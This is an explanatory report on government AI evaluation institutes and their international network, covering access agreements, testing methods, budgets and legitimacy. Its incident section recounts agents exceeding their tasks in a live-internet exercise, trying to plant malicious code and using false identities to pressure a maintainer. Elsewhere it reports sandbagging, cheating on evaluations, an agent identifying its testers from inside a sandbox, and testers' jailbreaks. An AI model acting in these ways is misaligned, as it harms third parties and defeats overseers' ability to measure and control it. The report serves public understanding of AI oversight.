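# International bodies for evaluating advanced AI systems and their political legitimacy

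## What are government AI evaluation institutes, and how did they come to form a network?

A government AI evaluation institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, both called the AI Safety Institute, and about a dozen governments have since followed or announced plans to. In November 2024, ten founding members linked their institutes and offices in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) in December 2025. Most of the institutes are small. They cannot give companies orders, and they see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

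### Judging a system from the outside

Governments created these bodies because a company that builds an AI model knows far more about it than anyone else. The company holds the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the records of its training and the results of its internal tests. An official who wants to know whether the model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus can only examine the product once it is on sale and read whatever the company chose to publish.

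Published material rarely settles such a question. Outsiders usually cannot learn from it the exact conditions under which a company ran a test, whether the result holds in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that full disclosure would not solve the problem, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret.

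The Washington think tank IFP describes the same gap from the American government's side. Competition keeps much of the knowledge about frontier capabilities secret, and policymakers get infrequent briefings that tend to be general and sanitised. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model able to carry out large-scale cyberattacks with little human help, the agency that defends American critical infrastructure still had no access to it. IFP was arguing for a larger budget for the American institute and had reason to stress the government's ignorance, but the agency's lack of access is fairly concrete evidence of the gap.

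A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Brundage and colleagues draw the line at one year behind the state of the art, so an unchanged model can drop out of the class as newer ones overtake it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards resist attempts to get around them. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model to the public, while there is still time to add safeguards or postpone the release.

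Pre-deployment evaluation depends on the developer's cooperation, because nobody else has the model yet. The developer usually lets an institute test its models under a contract called an access agreement. In the United States, companies enter these agreements voluntarily, according to *Careers at CAISSI*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American institute's parent body. Brundage and colleagues found that developers generally write a separate contract for each outside assessor, that the public seldom sees the terms, and that developers can substantially shape the timing, scope and publication of the work.

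An institute needs no permission to evaluate an open-weight model, because anyone may download the weights, but the evaluation then happens after release. For example, the American institute assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai put the weights online in June 2026.

An institute that tests foreign models may need the goodwill of the developer's home government as well as the developer's consent. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the British institute had resumed testing such models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

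### How an institute differs from a regulator, a standards body and an auditor

Unlike regulators, the British and American institutes cannot enforce binding rules, demand documents, impose fines or keep a product off the market. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that no one in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the American institute. The EU's AI Office is the exception within the Network because it enforces part of the EU's AI Act.

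Standards bodies write common specifications, such as how to measure a property of a product or what counts as sound practice, and companies adopt them by choice or because a law or a customer requires it. An evaluation institute instead examines a particular model and reports on it. The boundary is blurred in the United States, because the American institute is part of NIST, which is itself a standards body. The institute has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. According to NIST's description, CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also helps industry develop voluntary standards, assesses the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and represents American interests abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

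Private auditors are the closest counterpart to the institutes. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would have deep but secure access to information that the company does not publish. Such an audit would cover more than institutes mostly do, including how the company protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally before release, and how its managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels, the lowest of which corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

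Private auditors and public institutes also differ in their funding and their access to secret information. A private auditor is commonly paid by the companies it examines, and Brundage and colleagues want to reduce this dependence by finding other ways to pay auditors. A public institute is funded by taxes and can work with intelligence and defence agencies that would not share their files with a private firm. Brundage and colleagues argue, however, that a market of auditors would keep the public from relying wholly on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. The disagreement is about whether it is worse for an auditor to depend on its clients or for an institute to depend on the politicians who fund and direct it. Both need access, so a country might well want both.

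### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The first institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government founded in April 2023 with an initial budget of £100 million. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to become the home of global AI safety regulation, and he argued that AI companies could not be left to "mark their own homework". In November 2023 he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, still headed by Ian Hogarth. The American government announced its own institute at the same time and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Japan followed in February 2024.

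Access was difficult from the beginning, and by April 2024 many companies had still not let the British institute test their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures. This gave governments a practical reason to cooperate, since developers would have to negotiate with each new institute that had its own methods, and its results might not match the others. That same month, Britain and the United States agreed to carry out at least one joint safety test.

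On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science and agreed to form a network of institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Six months later, on 21 November 2024, representatives met in San Francisco to launch the Network. The membership had changed slightly. Germany and Italy did not join individually, although the European Commission did, and Kenya joined as the only African member. Several of the ten members had no working institute yet, and the founders allowed for this by referring to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices".

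In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as a forum for technical expertise and chose four areas to begin with:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with the most relevant results shared among members;
- testing, including common best practices, joint testing exercises and the exchange of results from national evaluations;
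- guidance, above all shared ways of interpreting what a test result means;
- inclusion of countries and partners in all regions and at all levels of development, through information and technical tools.

The wording commits the members to very little. They "plan" to do these things, in line with their national mandates, and the text qualifies each of the four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement provides for no budget, secretariat or voting procedure, and it does not require members to share any particular result. Some members had a year of testing experience and others had not hired anyone, so a loose text was probably the only one they could agree on in 2024. It also let each government decide how much of the work to do.

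### The institutes compared

The founding members' bodies differ considerably in age, host organization and legal status. India and China were not founding members but have since set up their own bodies.

| Member | Founded | Host | Legal basis | Powers | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2023 | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Executive decision | Testing by agreement; no regulatory powers | Over 100 technical staff; an additional £120 million from the October 2026 budget |
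| United States | 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Executive decision; a bill to put it into law was before Congress in July 2026 | Testing by agreement; no regulatory powers | Less than a third of the British staff; about $15 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Japan | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Executive decision | Research and guidance; no regulatory powers | About 23 staff |
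| Singapore | 2024, from a research centre of 2022 | Nanyang Technological University, with the Infocomm Media Development Authority | Executive decision | Research and testing; no regulatory powers | S$10 million a year |
| European Union | 2024 | European Commission, DG Connect | Commission decision; powers under the AI Act | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine | — |
| Canada | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Executive decision | Research and testing; no regulatory powers | CA$50 million over five years |
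| South Korea | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Executive decision; later a provision in the AI Basic Act | Research and testing; no regulatory powers | Plan of 2024: at least 30 staff, 10 to 20 billion won a year |
| France | 2025 | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Executive decision | Research and testing; no regulatory powers | — |
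| Australia | Announced in November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Executive decision | Research and testing; no regulatory powers | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Kenya | No details of an institute when it joined | — | — | — | — |
| India (outside the founding group) | Announced in January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Government programme, the IndiaAI Mission | Research and standards; no regulatory powers | Up to ₹200 million (20 crore) to start with |
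| China (outside the founding group) | 2025 | No single ministry; an association of research institutions | — | Research and exchange; no regulatory powers | — |

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as it has called itself since 2025, is the responsibility of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up DSIT and distributed its functions. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, and the institute's official government page now places it there too. The institute's own website continued to describe it as part of DSIT after the change. Some accounts instead name the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which was created in the same reorganisation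 to house the prime minister's staff and the core functions of the Cabinet Office.

The move brought UK AISI closer to the prime minister. It also shows how insecure such a body is without a statutory basis, meaning an act of a legislature that creates it, fixes its duties, and prevents a minister from abolishing it alone. The prime minister could move the institute without legislation, and a successor could close it the same way.

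The American institute is in a similar position. Its many duties come from the commerce secretary and President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, and Congress has written none of them into law. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 a House committee unanimously advanced H.R. 9363, a bill to write them into law, with $20 million a year in funding. The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thought the institute needed closer to $100 million.

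Budgets are hard to compare because governments count spending differently and some figures cover several years. FedScoop reports that the US institute has $10 million for fiscal 2026, unchanged from the previous two years. IFP puts the total at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the institute is spreading over two years. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Based on IFP's figure, that would put the British budget at nearly $90 million a year, though this estimate relies on a journalist's ratio rather than an official annual figure.

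The British government promised an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. The comparison is a little unfair, since a larger government budget does not make a test suite more expensive to build, but the absolute gap is also wide, and the US, which has the smaller institute, is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

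Output is also easier to see in Britain. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT, then still the host department, credited UK AISI with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models and reaching access agreements with the major frontier developers. DSIT had good reason to be generous to its own institute, but Transformer offers some outside support. It reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American institute. At the end of September 2026, all six teams on CAISSI's careers page were listed as not hiring.

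### Legitimacy and authority

Whether anyone should heed such a body, and whether anyone will, are questions that political scientists treat under the headings of legitimacy and authority.

Legitimacy has a normative and a sociological meaning. A body is normatively legitimate if it has a right to deference, so that people have good reason to accept its decisions even when they would have decided otherwise. It is sociologically legitimate if the people affected believe that it has this right. A body can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. An honest court may be widely distrusted, for example, and a corrupt ruler may be popular. Surveys can show whether people trust an agency, but showing that they ought to trust it requires an argument.

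Theorists also ask where legitimacy comes from. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who wrote mainly about the European Union, distinguished two sources. Input legitimacy comes from who has a say, as when citizens elect the people who make the rules. Output legitimacy comes from results, as when the rules solve the problem people wanted them to solve. Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of European politics, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from how a body works between the vote and the result. It depends on whether the body's procedures are open, competent and free of conflicts of interest, and whether those affected get a hearing.

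A food safety agency, for example, has input legitimacy if an elected parliament set its goals and can change them. Its throughput legitimacy depends on whether it publishes its data, keeps inspectors away from companies they own shares in, and lets farmers and consumers comment on draft rules. It gains output legitimacy if fewer people fall ill from what they eat.

Schmidt argued that two of these sources, input and output, can partly compensate for each other. For example, citizens may accept a remote central bank as long as prices stay stable. Good procedure cannot make up for bad results or a missing vote, but bad procedure damages the other two sources. An agency caught taking bribes loses trust even if its decisions were right.

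People disagree about how far good results alone can make an institution legitimate. If they were enough, a benevolent dictator would be legitimate. People also disagree about what counts as a good result, and someone has to settle that before anyone can measure success. Defenders of independent agencies reply that these objections have less force for technical tasks with goals that nearly everyone shares. For example, few people want to vote on the permitted level of lead in drinking water. This is a good reply, but it holds only if the task really is technical, which is often disputed.

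Authority is the ability to have one's findings or rules followed without forcing or persuading people each time. For example, a pilot who hears from the control tower that a runway is occupied stays off it without asking for proof. Authority may rest on law, a record of being right, or other people's habit of complying. Legitimacy helps to produce authority but does not guarantee it.

Few international bodies have broader input legitimacy than the United Nations General Assembly, because almost every state belongs to it and each has one vote. But the Assembly has little output legitimacy, because most of its resolutions are only recommendations. Between 1992 and 2024 it called about thirty times for an end to the American embargo against Cuba, usually by an overwhelming majority, and the United States kept the embargo in place throughout.

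## How does an institute test a model, and what can it do with the result?

An evaluation of an unreleased model begins with a contract. The institute's staff then decide which dangers to look for, try to get the best performance they can out of the model, and compare that performance with what people can do. Finally, they send a report to the developer. The public may or may not see a summary later. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes most of these steps. The tests have become much harder since then.

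### The access agreement

The American institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, the institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the additions, also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

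The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. They also allow CAISI to test models in classified environments, which are computer systems where staff may handle secret information. This matters because a realistic test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may contain weapons secrets. Specialists from other parts of the government can join an evaluation, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

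By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. This number is hard to interpret because NIST did not list the models or explain how thorough each evaluation was.

The terms are not public, as is usual with such contracts, and in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without giving a reason, Transformer reports. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether, for instance, a developer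 may choose which version of a model it hands over or object to publication.

The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and each includes a commitment to work with the AI Security Institute (AISI). Such memoranda normally record intentions and create no legally enforceable duties. AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards.

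### Which model, and which version of it

An institute with limited staff has to choose which models to test. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems that seemed likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. One way to predict whether a system will do so is by the computing power used to train it, since capability tends to rise with it. UK AISI acknowledged that this method could miss other models that pose a risk.

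Which version of the model the institute tests matters as much. Before release, a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and usually adds filters. If such a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester still doesn't know whether it is able to. If it is, someone who stole the weights or found a jailbreak (an input that bypasses a model's safeguards) might still obtain the explanation.

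UK AISI therefore asks for both the version the developer intends to release and a "helpful only" version without the training to refuse. It also wants to be able to switch off the surrounding safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples). With both versions, testers can measure separately how dangerous the model's abilities are and how well the safeguards contain them. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they do not always do so.

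Testing time is short because the model may be finished only shortly before launch. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one. But nobody had worked out how close the resemblance must be, and UK AISI found in 2026 that two versions of the same model can differ considerably.

### Choosing the dangers and building the tests

UK AISI's 2024 programme covered four areas:

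- misuse, above all help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks;
- effects on individuals and society, such as the manipulation of people's beliefs;
- autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out long sequences of actions that could escape human oversight;
- the strength of safeguards against people who try to get around them.

It chose these because the potential harm was greatest or because the government had expertise that others lacked. Within each area, the staff try to work out the steps by which an ability could lead to harm. Writing code is harmless in itself, so they have to ask which coding skills would help someone attack, say, a power grid, and what else that person would need. They then build tests for those steps. If the danger comes from an amateur, the prompts should read like an amateur's, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between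 inexperienced users and AI systems. Where a direct test would be too dangerous, the staff use a safer task and have to show that it is a fair substitute.

The cheapest tests are sets of questions, with answers marked by another AI model using a scheme written by experts. The company Scale AI and the American institute recently developed one called DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67 per cent of the time. They mostly answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose. Scale keeps the data private because a model trained on the questions can score well without understanding the chemistry.

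Other methods cost more and are closer to real use. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and works through a task by itself. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or defeat its safeguards. An uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search, to measure how much the model adds. UK AISI considers uplift studies important for interpreting every other test, but these studies take too long to cover every danger.

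To fit all this into the weeks before a launch, UK AISI planned three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying increase over earlier models, staff spend one to two weeks on manual testing, including some red teaming. Only a large jump in ability or an alarming result leads to full red teaming and possibly an uplift study, which can take several weeks. However, a dangerous ability that the quick tests miss never gets the more thorough testing, and UK AISI listed such false negatives among its open questions.

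The institute also writes down its methods, its scoring rules and a draft of the report before it receives the model. Scientists call this preregistration. It saves time and makes it harder to adjust the standard after seeing the result.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model's score depends heavily on how testers use it. Evaluators try to bring out the model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. They vary the wording of prompts, fine-tune the model, and build software around it that lets it use tools, correct its errors and try again. They do this on practice tasks that are separate from the test, since tuning a model on the test itself would inflate its score.

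A model's score also depends on how much computation it is allowed. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a tester can limit how many a model may use on a task. When UK AISI tracks progress over time, it caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable. It allows 100 million on its larger simulations and expects performance to keep improving beyond that limit. A published score is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum, and an attacker who pays for more tokens might get better results from the same model.

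A score means little without a comparison, so UK AISI compares models with earlier models and with people, either experts or novices depending on the danger. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

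In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year, so the revision raised the estimated annual growth from a little under threefold to nearly sixfold.

These figures rest on limited human data. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and UK AISI has few human timings for them. The newest models can also solve nearly all the tasks in the suite. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

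### A simulated attack on a company network

For harder tests, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. The model has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, covers ten attempts by Anthropic's model. The model completed all 32 steps in three of them, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones.

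UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, a version from later in its development. In May AISI reported that this checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six could be luck. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, and six with one between about 26 and 88 per cent, so the ranges overlap widely. Cooling Tower gives better evidence of a real improvement, because no earlier model had completed it. For policy, it may matter more that the model improved without a new name or launch. An agreement that let an institute test only one version would have missed the change.

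The simulations are also easier than reality in some ways, because they have no human defenders or defensive software and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, some sceptics thought people were overreacting to Mythos, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch led to no catastrophe. That is a fair reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of damage. But developers normally release their models with filters, so the public does not get the model that the institute tests, and the absence of a catastrophe could just as well mean that the filters worked.

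### An evaluation that reached real people

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran an exercise to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs in all. To see what the models could do at their best, staff gave them live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as evaluators commonly did at the time. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent (a model that acts by itself with software tools) went beyond its task and took action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in the same run.

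In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases little more than human vigilance had prevented it.

About one in five of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, as did one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not show how often the models misbehave in general. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. This does not explain all the unsanctioned actions, because some occurred in runs with correct instructions.

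UK AISI described this as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. That claim is only partly convincing, because the staff had designed the exercise to compare two ranges and learned of the problem when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity had begun. They then stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI acknowledged that it had no system for monitoring the evaluation live and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks that a task is solvable, and planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

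The incident shows that an institute can itself create danger, since it runs the most capable models with the fewest safeguards. Such a lapse damages the institute's throughput legitimacy, but keeping quiet about it would have done more damage.

### What happens to the findings

UK AISI tries to give developers its findings before release, while there is still time to act on them. The best documented results come from 2025. In July, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Its testers built an attack that combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and it succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working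 with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

From May to August 2025, UK AISI also ran rounds of tests on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The tests produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed its product settings, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers for dangerous content.

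Government testers developed a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, and it evaded Anthropic's normal detection. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company restructured its safeguards because patching this one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

Both accounts come from the companies, which published them on the same day and had an interest in appearing cooperative. NIST cites the accounts as evidence of CAISI's usefulness, but that does not independently confirm them. Still, the companies described flaws in their own products in some detail and had no obvious reason to invent them.

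None of these cases shows a developer postponing or cancelling a release because of what an institute found. The US government did intervene in releases in 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer, relying partly on unnamed sources, found little sign that the results had influenced the decision. A developer may have delayed a launch after a bad result without any public record of it.

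The public sees only some of the findings. UK AISI publishes results for named models, including a September 2026 evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The American institute stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. UK AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. The UK government has said that it will use the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* to inform policy and guide its work with developers.

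Some secrecy is unavoidable because a full report could expose a company's trade secrets or teach readers how to misuse the model. The institute also has to keep its test questions hidden from the developer, and UK AISI has suggested guarantees that companies will not log what its testers type. UK AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that involve national security.

### What an institute cannot do

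The British and American institutes have no regulatory powers, so they cannot compel access to a model or block its release. Their governments can intervene in some cases, as the American government did with Mythos and Fable.

No institute can certify that a model is safe, either. A successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry it out under those conditions, but a failed one proves much less, because the model might succeed with better prompts, better tools or more computation. UK AISI said in 2024 that the science was too young for evaluations to serve as certificates.

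A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. It may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can also cheat, which may make it look more capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In an experiment published in April 2026, its engineers placed an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

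That experiment means testers cannot assume that a model mistakes a test for ordinary use, though it does not show that models act differently once they have recognised a test. Test results could be wrong in either direction, because a model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or more recklessly if it thinks its victims are fictional. UK AISI could not determine when the agents in the July incident understood that they were acting in the real world.

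### Does voluntary access make the evaluator dependent?

Critics of voluntary testing can argue that it gives a company power over the institute testing it. The developer decides whether the institute gets access to a model, which version it gets and for how long. An institute that embarrasses the company may get less access next time, so its staff have a reason to word their findings gently even if nobody threatens them. Institutes also rely on companies for information. UK AISI, for example, asks developers for the results of their internal tests to calibrate its own.

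The institute's role as an adviser adds to the problem. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work is meant to inform governments about risks and help developers make their systems more secure. An adviser who has spent months improving a company's safeguards may find it awkward to declare them inadequate. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American institute more money and support. A company might do that because it expects gentle treatment, or because it wants outside testing that people will believe.

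The reply is that cooperation brings deeper access than compulsion would. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for misuse. It also switched off individual protections on request, built special configurations for the testers and met them about once a week. Anthropic supplied versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, showed testers its classifiers' scores, and was in daily contact with them at critical times. OpenAI says this access allowed UK AISI to find failures that would have been much harder for attackers without it to discover. It is much harder for a law to make engineers mention their worries than to make a company hand over a model and specified documents.

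The published record also suggests that dependence has not silenced the British institute. It has reported dangerous abilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it named both companies in its account of the July incident while they were still working with it on the investigation. The record cannot show whether the institute softened or dropped other findings.

The reply is less persuasive on compulsion. The companies' accounts show that voluntary access can be deep, but they don't compare this with access under a legal duty. A law could also guarantee a minimum level of access, with voluntary cooperation adding to it. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles, publishes the data and sets standards. That agency can test cars already on sale, whereas an unreleased model is available only from its developer, so the case for a guaranteed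 minimum is, if anything, stronger for AI. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, so its experience may eventually allow a comparison between voluntary and compulsory access.

The documented successes also come from work in which the company and the institute wanted the same thing. A company benefits when someone finds a flaw in its safeguards before criminals do. Their interests differ when a finding would delay a profitable launch or contradict the company's public statements. The public record contains no example of voluntary access leading a developer to change its plans in such a case.

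## How do the institutes work together across borders?

The Network links ten members without a treaty. Since its mission statement provides for no budget or secretariat, the institutes' own employees do the work alongside their national duties. Members lead work on different subjects. Singapore, for example, co-leads the track on testing and evaluation, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

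Since the launch in San Francisco, members have met in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026. They held the last two meetings alongside major AI research conferences, where they could also talk to academics and companies.

The United States was the Network's first chair, as MeriTalk's *State, Commerce Launch International Network on AI Safety* reported in 2024. Britain became Network Coordinator in December 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, says only that Britain will help shape the work and mentions no power over other members. UK AISI has described the role as one for 2026, so it may later pass to someone else.

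A loose arrangement like this is cheap and does not need parliamentary approval, but a member can stop contributing without breaking any rule or announcing it.

### Three institutes, one model, different scores

The Network's most substantial work so far has been three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes ran the same tests on the same models to compare their methods.

| Exercise | Lead institutes | Models tested | Subject |
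|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom, Japan | Two unnamed models in each of two strands | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cyberattacks |

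The pilot used an open-weight model from Meta and three public benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that the institutes accepted this because they wanted to study the process of testing together.

One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore measured 89.9 per cent accuracy, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams then exchanged their code and the model's full answers. They found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's result for the same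 model rose to 96.2 per cent.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the model scored 82.7 in the United States, 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. These are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* (how much of what the model gives is correct) and recall *R* (how much of the correct answer it gives) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). This time the scores differed because the American institute chose to ask for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two chose basic ones. Debugging cannot remove such a gap, because the American institute was in effect measuring how the model performs with skilled prompting, while the others were measuring how it performs with ordinary prompting.

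The American institute also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had supplied worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests, as they did in the next exercise.

### Ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the second exercise. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated some of them on their own systems. Annotators in the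 participating institutes judged whether each response was acceptable, and a third AI model judged the same responses so that the institutes could compare its verdicts with the annotators'.

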